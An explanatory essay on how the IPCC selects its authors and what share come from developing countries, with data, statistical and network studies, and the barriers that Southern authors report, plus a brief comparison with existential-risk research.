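# Authors from developing countries in climate and disaster-risk assessment, and the lessons for existential and AI risk

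## How international risk assessments choose their authors

A scientific assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts review the published research on a question. The authors decide how far to rely on that research and explain what researchers know and where they still disagree, but they run no new experiments. Governments have commissioned assessments of the ozone layer, climate change, biodiversity and, more recently, advanced AI.

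The largest and most closely studied of these efforts is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988. It has 195 member governments, and its authors are volunteers. It works in cycles of roughly five to seven years. Its first report, AR1, appeared in 1990. For the seventh, AR7, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees.

Where those experts come from has been an issue from the beginning. Few officials can check thousands of pages of climate science for themselves, so they have to trust the people who wrote them. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, observed that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists had taken no part. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. Slade, Pathak and colleagues (2024), who had worked in the offices that supported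 the previous cycle, put this remark at the centre of their advice for AR7 in *Back to basics for the IPCC*.

### How the IPCC makes a report

The governments, meeting as the Panel, take all the major decisions by consensus. For each cycle they elect a Bureau, at present 34 unpaid scientists. Three Working Groups cover physical science (I), impacts and adaptation (II), and cutting emissions (III). Two co-chairs lead each group, and a small paid staff, the Technical Support Unit, does the daily work. Every government also names a focal point, the national office that nominates authors and collects the government's comments on drafts.

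The IPCC (2018) publishes its procedures for preparing a report, which the Panel last amended in 2013. Governments first approve an outline. Focal points, observer organisations (non-profit and UN bodies admitted by the Panel) and Bureau members then nominate experts, and the Bureau of the Working Group selects the authors from the nominees. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, and a second, which experts and governments review together. Governments then "accept" the full report as a whole and "approve" its short Summary for Policymakers line by line.

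Each chapter of an IPCC report usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who are responsible for the whole chapter. Lead authors each draft part of it. Contributing authors supply text, graphs or data, either at a lead author's request or on their own initiative, and the lead authors may edit or merge what they send. Review editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantial review comment, but don't write any of the chapter themselves. The IPCC counts all of these except contributing authors when it announces how many experts it has appointed.

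### One scientist's route into a chapter

A hypothetical hydrologist at a public university in Malawi, a low-income country in southern Africa, studies floods in informal settlements and wants to be a lead author for Working Group II in AR7. The steps and dates in this example are real, and most come from the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025).

A report's contents are settled before its authors are chosen. A scoping meeting of invited experts drafts the outline, and governments then agree it, as they did for AR7 in Hangzhou in February 2025. If no chapter has room for urban flooding, the Bureau has little reason to look for an expert on it. Governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage, according to *Governmental Approval*, a study of their role in the IPCC. An approved outline still leaves authors a good deal of leeway.

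The call for authors was open from 7 March to 17 April 2025. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) records that the Working Groups ran almost 20 regional webinars to publicise it. The webinar for southern Africa took place on 2 April, fifteen days before the call closed. Applicants needed a completed form and a CV in English of no more than four pages. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a global network of science academies, warned in a guide for applicants that some focal points would set earlier deadlines. Italy's was 10 April and Kenya's was 14 April.

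Her focal point decides whether to nominate her. Accounts differ on how selective focal points are. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, describes an office that assesses the applications and forwards a subset, whereas the InterAcademy Partnership told applicants that their focal point would probably submit whatever it received. Many countries nominate nobody, as Slade and colleagues point out. She can also apply through an observer organisation, either instead of her focal point or at the same time. The Bureau may also choose people it knows through their publications, which mainly helps those who are already well known.

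Working Group II received 1,541 nominations from 117 countries. Each Bureau member picked 60 people for the whole report, and these picks formed a long list. The co-chairs used it to propose coordinating lead authors and then a team for every chapter, returning to the full list of nominees where a subject or region was short of people. After several rounds of comment, the Bureau met in Geneva on 30 June and 1 July and chose 249 experts, about one in six nominees. The selection rate was higher for African nominees (44 of 191) and lower for Asian nominees (32 of 362).

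The InterAcademy Partnership told scientists from developing countries that relevant peer-reviewed publications would be among the most important factors, and that national assessments, other reports, and Indigenous and local knowledge also mattered. The Bureau also had to consider its limited money for developing-country authors' travel. The other two groups chose authors in a similar way. In Working Group III, Bureau members ranked the nominees independently and, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025), looked for coordinating lead authors who could run an international team. All three groups reported their procedures and totals to the Panel, but none explained why it preferred one nominee to another, so unsuccessful applicants and researchers studying the process can only guess at the reasons.

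Nominees whom the Bureau selects earn nothing for the work. Lead authors must attend four week-long meetings as well as regular online calls, and the InterAcademy Partnership estimates that a coordinating lead author spends a total of two and a half to three months on the work over three years. A nominee's head of department therefore also has a say in whether she takes part. Nominees who are not selected are invited to register as expert reviewers, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*.

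Her two coordinating lead authors oversee who writes what in the chapter. She can recruit contributing authors, which is one of the few decisions she shares in. Rules also limit the literature she can use. Peer-reviewed work has priority, but the team may cite a report by a government or research institute after checking its quality. A Portuguese-language study from neighbouring Mozambique needs a summary or abstract in English. If her colleagues disagree with her, the lead authors must still record her view if it is scientifically valid.

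Governments accept her chapter without going through it sentence by sentence, and the authors then change it only to keep it consistent with the summary, so it stays largely as the team wrote it. Far more people will read the summary, which the co-chairs are responsible for drafting. Coordinating lead authors attend the approval session, where governments must agree on every line of the summary.

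She also cannot tell her university when the chapter will appear. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timeline for AR7, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported. On 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on dates again. According to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, the small island states, the Least Developed Countries (which include Malawi) and many developed countries wanted all three reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted, arguing among other things that more time would allow wider participation. Developing countries were on both sides, and each side had an argument about fairness.

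### The rules on developing-country authors

In 1993, three years after AR1, the IPCC amended its procedures so that every chapter should have at least one lead author from a developing country, with financial support for at least one. The current wording is "at least one and normally two or more". Slade and colleagues link this wording to changes that followed a 2010 outside review of the IPCC. Working Groups I and III both cited the rule as a basis for choosing their AR7 teams.

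This minimum is low, since a Working Group III chapter in AR7 has between 10 and 21 authors and two people would make up roughly a tenth to a fifth of the team. The rule is also weak. It is one of several things that a team "shall aim to reflect", along with a range of expertise, gender balance and a mixture of newcomers and veterans, and a Bureau that falls short only has to tell the Panel how far it met the aims. For chapters on particular regions, the IPCC should also make every effort to engage experts from the region. But the minimum does not distinguish between Brazil and Malawi, so a chapter could meet it in every cycle without including anyone from a low-income country.

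By custom, and well beyond what the written rules require, each IPCC Working Group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, so developing-country scientists take part in drawing up the author lists. The two co-chairs have had less equal staff support. In practice, the developed-country co-chair's government hosts and pays for the Technical Support Unit, although in AR6 some staff worked alongside the developing-country co-chairs, and for AR7 the IPCC lists offices in China, Singapore and Malaysia.

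Slade and colleagues describe an aspiration to a 50/50 split between developed and developing countries across the author teams as a whole. AR7 reached it on the IPCC's own count, with 51 per cent of authors from developing countries and "economies in transition", the IPCC's term for mostly former communist states. The target is not in the written procedures, so a future Bureau could let it lapse without asking governments to amend them.

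### Disaster risk and existential risk

Research on disaster risk has no single body like the IPCC. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction commissions work from outside researchers for its regular Global Assessment Report, and governments do not nominate the authors or approve the wording. Integrated Research on Disaster Risk, an international programme that began in 2010 with the backing of the UN office and the world's science councils, coordinates research, and regional networks of universities do much of the remaining work. Disaster researchers encountered the IPCC's procedures when they worked on its special report on extreme events and disasters. According to the IPCC, more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo in March 2009 to advise on whether to write the report. The Panel took up the proposal in Antalya the following month. Disaster researchers therefore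 have experience of both government nomination and looser arrangements in which an editor or a network convenor chooses the writers.

Existential-risk research studies threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or uncontrolled AI. It developed after 2000 in a handful of institutes, mostly in Britain and the United States, and much of its money came from a few wealthy donors. Its authors are the people these institutes hire and anyone else who chooses to write, and no one appoints them. Critics, including Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, object that such a small group of similar people should not define and rank dangers on behalf of everyone alive. The IPCC is the natural comparison because it has had to answer the same complaint in writing. It has a public procedure for choosing authors and a stated minimum from developing countries,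 and after each report it publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Existential-risk research has no shared equivalent of any of these.

### Which country an author belongs to

A body that copied the IPCC's rule would first have to decide who counts as an author from a developing country. The usual criteria are the country where the author works, the author's citizenship, and the country where the author trained, which generally means where the university that awarded the doctorate is. The IPCC's author lists for AR7 give workplace and citizenship, but anyone who wants to know where an author trained has to work it out from CVs.

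Tandon found that 42 per cent of AR7 authors work in the Global South (here Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia without Japan, and the Pacific islands), but half are citizens of countries there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 hold other citizenships, including Kenyan and Chilean. There is less movement in the other direction. For example, 13 authors work in Saudi Arabia, but only five are Saudi citizens. The difference between counting by workplace and by citizenship probably also explains why the IPCC counts 111 countries among its AR7 authors and Tandon counts 90.

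Bureau members have to decide case by case which country or region an author represents. Slade and colleagues write that it may seem common sense that an author who moves abroad halfway through a cycle still represents their country of origin. They find it much harder to classify someone who was born in the Global South but has worked in the North for many years, or someone from the North who has settled in the South, and they offer no general answer.

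There may be no single best measure of who counts as a developing-country author, because the right measure depends on the reason for wanting these authors. Workplace is the best guide to whether institutions in poorer countries are gaining experience and standing. Citizenship is closer to Bolin's concern that governments be confident their own scientists took part. If the hope is that authors from elsewhere will bring different questions and methods, training matters more, because a team could be evenly balanced by citizenship while most of its members had trained in the same few departments. The Malawian hydrologist with a doctorate from Leeds counts by citizenship and workplace, but would count by citizenship alone if she took a job in Leeds.

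## Author counts and career networks

About 100 people wrote AR1 (1990), and 11 per cent of them worked in the Global South. By AR6, completed in 2023, the share had risen to 38 per cent. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), the source of these figures, covers the coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors of the first six assessments, but not the far more numerous contributing authors. Tandon later extended the count to AR7, where 280 of the 664 authors, or 42 per cent, work in the Global South.

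The United States' share of authors fell the most, from almost 30 per cent in AR1 to about 10 per cent in AR6 (74 people) and 8 per cent in AR7 (55 people). Politics explains some of the latest fall. In February 2025 President Trump ordered scientists at NOAA, the federal agency for weather and oceans, to stop work on IPCC assessments, and NOAA went from eight authors in AR6 to one in AR7. But the latest US fall can't account for the whole rise in the Global South's share. If the United States had kept its AR6 share, it would have about 13 more authors in AR7, and even if each had replaced someone from the Global South, the South's share would still be 40 per cent.

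The figures for the middle of the period are less reliable. When the IPCC chose the AR5 authors in 2010, the IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, put the share from developing countries and economies in transition at about 30 per cent. The IPCC later gave 37 per cent. Replacements among the authors or a different list of countries may explain the gap. The share rose by 7 percentage points between AR5 and AR6 if measured from the IPCC's figure, or by about 14 if measured from the IISD's.

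### One list, three percentages

The share of AR7 authors from developing countries depends on the definition used. It is 42 per cent by workplace, 50 per cent (about 332 people) by citizenship, and 51 per cent (340 people across the three Working Groups) by the IPCC's own grouping.

The last two figures are close partly by coincidence, since they count somewhat different people. Both appear to rest on citizenship, but they use different lists of countries. Tandon's list is purely geographical, so it puts all of Europe in the North, and Singapore and the Gulf states in the South. The IPCC adds economies in transition, some of which are in Europe, to the developing countries.

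An author can be classed as Northern or Southern depending on whether the measure is birthplace, citizenship, workplace or training. Yamina Saheb, an energy policy analyst who was a lead author in AR6, was born in Algeria, holds French and Algerian citizenship, and works in Paris. Saheb first approached the French focal point, which warned that competition among French applicants would be extremely tough. The Algerian focal point then put the application forward, with France's support, and it succeeded. The IPCC's data list Saheb's citizenship as Algerian and country as France, so Saheb counts as Southern by citizenship and Northern by country. José Marengo, who has worked on eight IPCC reports, was born in Peru, took a doctorate in the United States and has worked mostly in Brazil.

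In AR7, where every author has an entry for both workplace and citizenship, counting by citizenship instead of workplace adds about 50 people to the Southern total in that cycle alone. In 2023 Tandon thought the choice made little difference to the long-run picture, because fewer than 60 of roughly 4,000 entries combined a Northern country with a Southern one. But the older lists do not record citizenship, so they could not have shown such a difference. Only the workplace figures go back to 1990, so they are the right ones for the trend, though they probably understate how many authors have personal ties to the Global South.

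### Differences between Working Groups and regions

The figures below compare AR6 and AR7 more closely, using the IPCC's reports on author selection. They cover people from developing countries and economies in transition.

| Working Group | AR6 authors | AR7 nominees | AR7 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (physical science) | 98 of 232 (42%) | 485 of 1,019 (48%) | 88 of 193 (46%) |
| II (impacts and adaptation) | 115 of 261 (44%) | 782 of 1,541 (51%) | 139 of 249 (56%) |
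| III (cutting emissions) | 109 of 226 (48%) | 590 of 1,211 (49%) | 113 of 222 (51%) |

Working Group I has had the lowest share of Southern authors in every cycle. According to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group Bureaux* (2018), only 60 of its 255 AR5 authors, or 23 per cent, came from developing countries and economies in transition. The share nearly doubled in AR6. It rose again in AR7 because the group shrank by 39 places but lost only ten developing-country authors. Almost all of the AR7 increase in developing-country authors came from Working Group II, which added 24 while its total fell by 12. Working Group III added four.

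The share of authors from developing countries follows their share of nominations quite closely. Across the three Working Groups, developing countries and economies in transition accounted for 49 per cent of AR7 nominations and 51 per cent of the chosen authors. For Working Group I in AR6, the figures were 40 and 42 per cent. Working Group II was an exception in both cycles. In AR6 it chose a smaller share (44 per cent) than it received (48 per cent), and in AR7 it chose a larger one. Overall, the Bureaus do not seem to be turning away developing-country nominees at an unusual rate. To go much beyond half, they will probably need more nominations from developing countries, or will have to favour those nominees more strongly than they have so far. The totals do not show how many qualified people never applied or were not nominated by their focal point.

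The regional figures are more uneven. The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026), a progress report that now also covers geography, puts Africa at 15.7 per cent of AR7 authors (about 104 people), South America at 9.9 per cent (about 66) and Europe at 29.1 per cent (about 193). Africa's gains were concentrated in Working Group II. According to the IPCC, the number of African authors there rose from 25 to 44 and the number of South Americans from 17 to 31, while in Working Group I the number of Africans fell from 25 to 22 and South America gained one author.

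Tandon counts authors by workplace and finds only about 70 in Africa. If the IPCC's regional figures go by citizenship, as its totals for developing countries seem to, roughly a third of African authors work on other continents. For South America, Tandon's count is higher than the IPCC's, at about 80 authors. The most likely reason is a difference in regional boundaries, since the IPCC groups Central America and the Caribbean with the United States and Canada.

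Whether these numbers are low depends on what they are compared with. South America has about a twentieth of the world's people and nearly a tenth of the authors. Africa has a little under a fifth of the people and a slightly smaller share of the authors. Asia is the most underrepresented region by population, with more than half of the world's people and 18.2 per cent of the authors. Its author count also fell, from 47 to 41 in Working Group I and from 42 to 32 in Working Group II. Population is a crude standard for choosing scientists, but anyone who argues for wider authorship on behalf of the people at risk has to take it seriously.

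Regional totals also hide concentration within regions. In Tandon's count of every report up to AR6, South Africa ranks highest among African countries, at eighteenth. In AR7 the University of Cape Town alone has ten authors, about one in seven of those who work in Africa. None of the three Working Groups' selection reports sorts authors by national income, so a gain for "developing countries" could consist entirely of Brazilians, Chinese and South Africans. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to the chances of someone like the Malawian hydrologist.

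### What predicts a country's number of authors

In *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why*, Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011) asked why some countries have many authors and others have none. They counted authors by country in the first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007. Their total of 4,394 is well over twice Tandon's for the same reports, so it presumably includes contributing authors. More than 75 per cent of the authors came from Europe and North America, and 45 per cent of countries had never had an author. All of these countries were outside Annex I, the list of industrialised countries in the 1992 UN climate convention.

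Counts like these are awkward to analyse. Many countries have zero authors and a few have hundreds, so an ordinary regression, which assumes that the errors are of similar size everywhere, fits them badly. Ho-Lem and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a method designed for uneven counts. It models the logarithm of a country's expected number of authors, μ, as a weighted sum of the country's characteristics:

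log μ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The model also allows the actual counts to vary around μ more than chance alone would produce. Their variance is μ + αμ², where α is estimated from the data. Because the model works with logarithms, each characteristic multiplies the expected count. For example, if speaking English had a weight of 0.92, an English-speaking country would be expected to have about 2.5 times as many authors as an otherwise identical country.

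Four characteristics were statistically significant: income per person, population, the level of higher education, and whether the country is English-speaking. Among countries outside Annex I, English-speaking ones had 2.5 times the participation of the rest. This suggests that Malawi, where English is an official language, would have higher participation than neighbouring Portuguese-speaking Mozambique, other things being equal.

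The language result is hard to interpret because most English-speaking developing countries are former British colonies, and many of their universities have long-standing links with British ones. A regression across countries cannot easily separate the advantage of writing in English from the advantage of knowing people at universities such as Reading or Oxford. Translation and editing would help if the language itself matters most, but would do much less if the connections matter more.

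Ho-Lem and colleagues also compared each region's number of authors with the number the model predicted. The small island nations of Oceania fell furthest short. South American and Asian countries had fewer authors than their wealth, population and education implied, and African countries had more, although they had few authors overall. Africa's low numbers therefore reflected poverty and thin university systems, and something, perhaps deliberate recruitment, was already raising them. This does not mean that Africa had enough authors. The model uses low income and low enrolment to explain the low numbers, but a critic of the IPCC would call them the injustice that needs correcting.

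AR7 fits this pattern in one respect, since Working Group II again chose a much larger proportion of its African nominees than of its Asian ones. The figure of 45 per cent has no exact AR7 equivalent, because it describes countries that had never taken part up to 2007. Tandon counted authors from more than 120 countries over the IPCC's history up to 2023. The IPCC lists 111 countries in AR7, so about 84 of its 195 members, or 43 per cent, have no author in the current cycle. If authors are counted by the country they work in, about 105 members have none.

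### Who writes with whom

A count treats every author as equal. To find out whether they are, some researchers have turned to network analysis. They draw each author as a point and join two points with a line if the two people have written a paper together. They can then calculate each author's betweenness, which measures how often that person lies on the shortest route between two others. For an author v it is the sum, over every pair of other authors s and t, of

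σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. Suppose Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chen, but Ana has never written with Chen. Ben's betweenness is 1 and the other two score 0. Someone who is the only link between two groups of ten people scores 100.

Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, applied this to 273 authors of the AR5 report on cutting emissions. The scores were very uneven, and a few authors were highly connected. The study also reconstructed the authors' careers from CVs and found that universities in the United States and Britain dominated their training.

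In *Narrowing the climate field* (2017), Hughes and Paterson, who had worked on the earlier study, examined who made up the well-connected minority. They added a survey and data on authors' previous IPCC service and the number of their papers cited in the AR5 report. They then identified a group of 44, consisting of the 20 authors with the highest betweenness and everyone with more than 15 papers cited in the report. Thirty-nine were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Hughes and Paterson admit that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary but doubt that moving them would change much.

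The 44 were more experienced than AR5's authors as a whole. The IPCC described 73 per cent of AR5's authors as newcomers, but only 32 per cent of the 44 had never worked on an earlier assessment or special report, and more than half had served in at least two previous cycles. Newcomers can therefore join the teams in large numbers without quickly joining the group whose work the report relies on most.

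Citations were split more unevenly between regions than authorship was. Southern authors were 101 of the 279 people on Hughes and Paterson's list, or 36 per cent. Forty-nine of them, almost half, had no papers cited in the report, compared with only 22 of the 178 Northern authors. The three coordinating lead authors with no cited papers were all from the South. The 38 most-cited authors received 53 per cent of all citations to work by the report's own authors. Thirty-six of them were based in the European Union or the United States, and the other two worked in Brazil and South Africa.

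One possible explanation is that the uncited Southern authors published less on the subject. Another is that the chapter teams overlooked their work, for instance because it wasn't in English. Hughes and Paterson mention both but cannot choose between them, because they counted what the report cited and not what was available to cite. Uncited authors can still be useful, since someone who has run a national energy programme may know a good deal that never appeared in a journal. But citations affect standing within a team, so a developing-country author with none starts at a disadvantage.

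The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, was unusually central. It specialises in computer models of energy use and emissions. Nineteen of the 279 authors had worked there at some point, including ten of the group of 44. Adding people who had written papers with its current or former staff brings the total to 99, a little over a third of the whole team, including 34 of the 44. Universities in Brazil, Mexico and China, and the University of Tokyo, formed a looser cluster. Except for Roberto Schaeffer of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, their researchers were connected to the centre almost entirely through a few people at the central institutions, rather than through one another.

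Part of this is true by construction, because Hughes and Paterson chose the 44 partly for their connections. It is also unclear whether the connections or the appointments came first, since serving on the IPCC evidently creates some of the ties that make its authors look like a closed circle. At the first meeting of AR5's authors in 2011, the organisers invited chapter teams to look for gaps in the literature and consider how to fill them before the deadline. The team for the chapter on agriculture and forestry responded with a joint article signed by all its authors except the review editors. Four of the article's 17 authors had no other work cited in the report. Among 95 moderately cited authors, the average number of co-authors rose by about 50 per cent after 2011, mainly because a fairly small number of them became much better connected.

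This is mildly encouraging for newcomers from developing countries, since service can bring them into the network. It also gives veterans a self-reinforcing advantage, because they know that such gaps are coming and have collaborators ready to fill them. In the survey, 92 per cent of respondents from the 44 were already working with others on material for AR6, compared with 46 per cent of all respondents. However, only 62 of the 275 people surveyed replied, and the figure for the 44 may be based on as few as a dozen people.

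The IPCC's data for AR7 do not record training or co-authorship, so they provide no comparable network figures. Two changes suggest that authors may now come from a wider circle. The IPCC reports that Working Group III chose 133 newcomers for AR7, compared with 102 for AR6. IIASA, which ranked third among institutions in Tandon's count of reports up to AR6, has seven AR7 authors across all three groups, fewer than Cape Town and the same number as the University of the West Indies. But the agricultural research network CGIAR and Imperial College London now have the most authors, and neither is new to international science. A fall in the number of current staff is also weak evidence about former staff and co-authors, who made up most of IIASA's network in AR5.

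### The authors who draft the summaries

Far fewer people draft the Summary for Policymakers than write the full report. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) counted who drafted the summaries of all three Working Groups in AR5 and AR6. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the drafters. The United States (14 per cent), Germany (10 per cent) and Britain (10 per cent) together supplied just over a third.

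The network study found a similar pattern in AR5's Working Group III, where 53 per cent of the summary's authors belonged to the network around IIASA, compared with 36 per cent of all authors. Each chapter usually sends two people, often its coordinating lead authors, and the co-chairs look for drafters who can explain findings clearly and confidently to government delegates. These requirements are sensible for a week of negotiation in English, but they also favour people who have done it before and people who work in English every day.

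Political position seems to matter as well. Of the 14 countries, all but the Netherlands had a co-chair or another member on the Bureau. The association could run in either direction, since countries with strong climate science tend both to win Bureau seats and to produce good drafters. Brazil, India and South Africa have become important contributors. In AR4 (2007), by contrast, nine countries accounted for 78 per cent of the drafters of Working Group I's summary, and China was the only developing country among them. AR7 has no figure yet because its summaries have not been written. When they are, the drafters' nationalities will be a better guide to who shapes the IPCC's best-known statements than the 51 per cent in its announcement.

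### Shared training and shared views

Based on their data, Corbera and colleagues suggested that if so many authors pass through the same universities and institutes, recruiting from more countries may bring in fewer new points of view than its supporters expect. This matters because much of the case for wider authorship, in climate science and elsewhere, rests on the hope that people from different places will notice different things.

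The career data suggest that shared institutional backgrounds could have influenced the assessment, and in a few chapters this is a real concern. Seventeen of Working Group III's AR5 authors had studied or worked at Harvard. Eight of them worked on the two main policy chapters, on international cooperation and national policy, and made up around a quarter of each team. If Harvard has a characteristic approach to climate policy, these authors had a good chance to bring it into both chapters.

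Elsewhere the overlap is smaller than the word "dominate" implies. Six universities (Harvard, Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Tsinghua and Tokyo) each trained at least five authors, and together they trained 16 per cent of the total. The other 84 per cent took their doctorates at many other institutions. British universities together trained many authors, but none trained as many as five. Two authors "trained in Britain" could be an economist and a soil scientist from different universities who have little else in common.

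The larger problem is that neither study measured anyone's views. People who write papers together or trained in the same department can still disagree about carbon taxes or each other's models. Where authors do agree, their discipline may explain it better than their university, since economists are the largest group among the 44. There is also a selection effect, because students who leave developing countries for a doctorate in California may already have differed from their classmates who stayed.

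Training abroad can affect what a scientist works on. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian who served in three assessments, took a doctorate in France and came to climate research through French colleagues, when many people in the Global South saw climate change as a problem for the North to fix. A CV cannot show whether France also influenced La Rovere's conclusions about who should cut emissions, and by how much.

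A proper test would compare developing-country authors who trained at home with others from the same countries and disciplines who trained abroad. Researchers could ask both groups to judge the same disputed questions, such as how to divide responsibility for past emissions, or examine their comments on the same drafts. If the two groups answered similarly, and both differed from their Northern colleagues, place of training would matter less than Corbera and colleagues feared. If those who trained abroad agreed with their Northern colleagues instead, selecting authors for a wider range of views would require considering where they studied as well as their nationality.

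## Obstacles that developing-country authors report

An appointed author can still have little say in what a chapter contains. Debra Roberts, a South African local-government practitioner who co-chaired Working Group II in AR6, told Tandon that "there's a big difference between achieving better numbers and actually having agency". The IPCC has known about many of the reasons since 1990, when its special committee on developing countries listed insufficient information, insufficient communication, too few people, institutional difficulties and too little money. The committee's term ended with the first assessment cycle.

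*Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what authors go through. The four social scientists who wrote it followed AR6 for five years, attended twelve lead author meetings and carried out more than 200 interviews. They chose some chapter teams as case studies and interviewed every willing member at each meeting to see how their opinions of the process changed. No outside researchers had been allowed into these meetings before. The IPCC gave the team no official access to the sessions where authors wrote their chapters, although some groups let them in anyway. The researchers therefore had to rely on what authors told them for much of what happened in arguments over the text.

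### Getting nominated

Some scientists are passed over before the Bureau sees their names. For *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, Standring and Lidskog (2021) interviewed authors, co-chairs, focal points and support staff, most of whom had worked with Working Groups I and II. One interviewee said that in some countries an official picks senior male scientists who often know nothing about climate change. Standring told Tandon that the choice can also be essentially political, and that candidates may have to be "friendly" to the government.

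An AR6 author from Africa never heard back from the national focal point and had to apply through an observer organisation. This author suspected that inactive focal points were one reason Africa had so few authors. It is hard to estimate how many potential authors the IPCC lost this way, because if a country nominates nobody, its scientists don't appear in any later survey of authors, and some may never have heard of the call.

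The Bureau and its staff can make up for some of this. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees described looking for better nominations in Africa and telling Bureau members about leading regional researchers whose publication records made them look weaker than they were. Another described choosing authors in three rounds. First, a vote picked the candidates with the best scientific qualifications. The support staff then proposed names to improve regional balance and diversity. These two rounds filled up to about 80 per cent of the places, and the rest went to people from missing disciplines.

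This seems a sensible way to build a team, but it could cause trouble for people chosen in the second round if their colleagues think they are only there for balance. There is some evidence that authors think this way about women. In a survey by the IPCC's Task Group on Gender (2019), 29 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men said someone had implied that they were in the IPCC only because of their gender. O'Reilly and colleagues describe a similar burden on scientists constantly asked to fill the "diversity slot".

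### Time, money and visas

The Task Group sent its survey to 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies. According to Tandon, lack of time was the most common obstacle, named by 55 per cent. About a third named each of the next four obstacles: childcare, lacking the confidence to challenge others, problems with computers or research materials, and inadequate financial support from their own country.

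Authors everywhere are short of time, but some get more help from their employers than others. O'Reilly and colleagues found that some universities in the United States and Europe reduced authors' teaching or other duties, while authors at institutions that could not afford this did the IPCC's work on top of their usual jobs. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, who received no Brazilian funding for his IPCC work, used to joke with Northern colleagues that climate change was his hobby. Roberts noticed that as AR6 dragged on, the authors who dropped away were those under the most pressure and with the fewest resources. They were often from the Global South and had less help with money, children or elderly relatives.

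Travel is a partial exception, because the IPCC has a Trust Fund, paid for mainly by wealthier governments, to help authors from developing countries attend meetings. Prabir Patra, a Working Group I author who grew up in India and works in Japan, told Tandon that this support was generous and that Southern participants almost always received at least part of their costs. But Slade and colleagues, who saw the arrangements from the organisers' side, complained that the Fund imposed "painfully long and arduous travel itineraries", which in some cases made it impossible to attend.

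Visa requirements can also keep authors from attending meetings. An African author told O'Reilly and colleagues that there was no embassy in her state, so she had to fly to another city to apply for a visa for the Working Group III meeting in Delhi in October 2019. She missed the meeting and then found it hard to catch up with her team's writing. A colleague from the same university obtained an Indian visa but got only as far as Frankfurt, because he also needed a transit visa. Delhi was an especially bad meeting to miss because it was one of only two that the group held in person during AR6. The pandemic moved the last two online.

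Authors who reach a meeting may still miss its informal conversations. Those from low-income countries sometimes stay in cheaper hotels away from the venue, where they get to know one another but not their better-funded colleagues, who talk over breakfast or in the hotel lounge in the evening. Staying closer may mean spending their own savings. Parents of young children also find it hard to join evening conversations, and the meeting in Faro, Portugal, was the only AR6 meeting with on-site childcare.

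### Papers, software and connections

An author's main task is to read and judge published research, much of which is behind paywalls. Yamina Saheb considers these paywalls the biggest barrier for experts from the Global South. In AR6 the IPCC offered them access through the library of the UN Environment Programme, but Slade and colleagues call the service ineffective. Authors could not search the literature themselves and had to send requests to librarians, who did not have all the papers. Often a Northern co-author ended up emailing the article as a favour.

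Very few people used the library, at least in Working Group I. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) received replies from 152 of the group's 234 authors and review editors. Only 3 per cent of those who answered the question about the library, or about four people, had used it. Even if all four were from developing countries, they would have made up less than a tenth of the respondents from those countries.

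Most of those who commented said their institutions gave them enough access, so the need may have been smaller than Saheb's account implies. The service may also have been too slow to be worth the trouble. A lead author from Africa called it fundamental for anyone who wanted "(legal) access" to the full range of literature, which suggests some authors were finding papers in other ways. The need could well be greater among Working Group II authors at small universities or in local government.

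Some countries block Google Docs, and Working Group I avoided online spreadsheets for handling reviewers' comments partly because several authors could not open them. As a result, everyone had to merge separate files by hand, and sometimes two people answered the same comment.

When meetings moved online in 2020, the African author who had missed Delhi joined by mobile phone. She was in lockdown without wifi at home and had to buy more data every other day. Her connection was often good enough for her to join but too poor for her to speak. The survey of Working Group I suggests that others had similar experiences. Of those who answered yes or no, 89 per cent of developed-country authors but only 66 per cent of developing-country authors saw any positives in virtual working that the IPCC should keep. Developing-country authors were also more likely to want training for coordinating lead authors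 and meetings with the other Working Groups to take place in person. Connors and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effects of virtual working from those of the pandemic. Still, the results suggest that online meetings are not a simple solution to visa problems, since the authors who have the most trouble getting visas may also have the poorest connections.

Online meetings also have to suit people in many time zones. A coordinating lead author from the South-West Pacific reported that late-night and middle-of-the-night calls had damaged their health. This obstacle depends on time zone rather than income, so it affects New Zealanders as much as Fijians.

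### Speaking and being taken seriously

All IPCC meetings of authors take place in English. In the Task Group's survey, 76 per cent of respondents agreed that people who did not speak or write English well were treated with respect, and 65 per cent agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully. Some authors who find speaking English difficult send their views in writing instead. Fluent speakers can have difficulties too. Patra, who speaks English with an Indian accent, says that people find British and American accents easier to follow.

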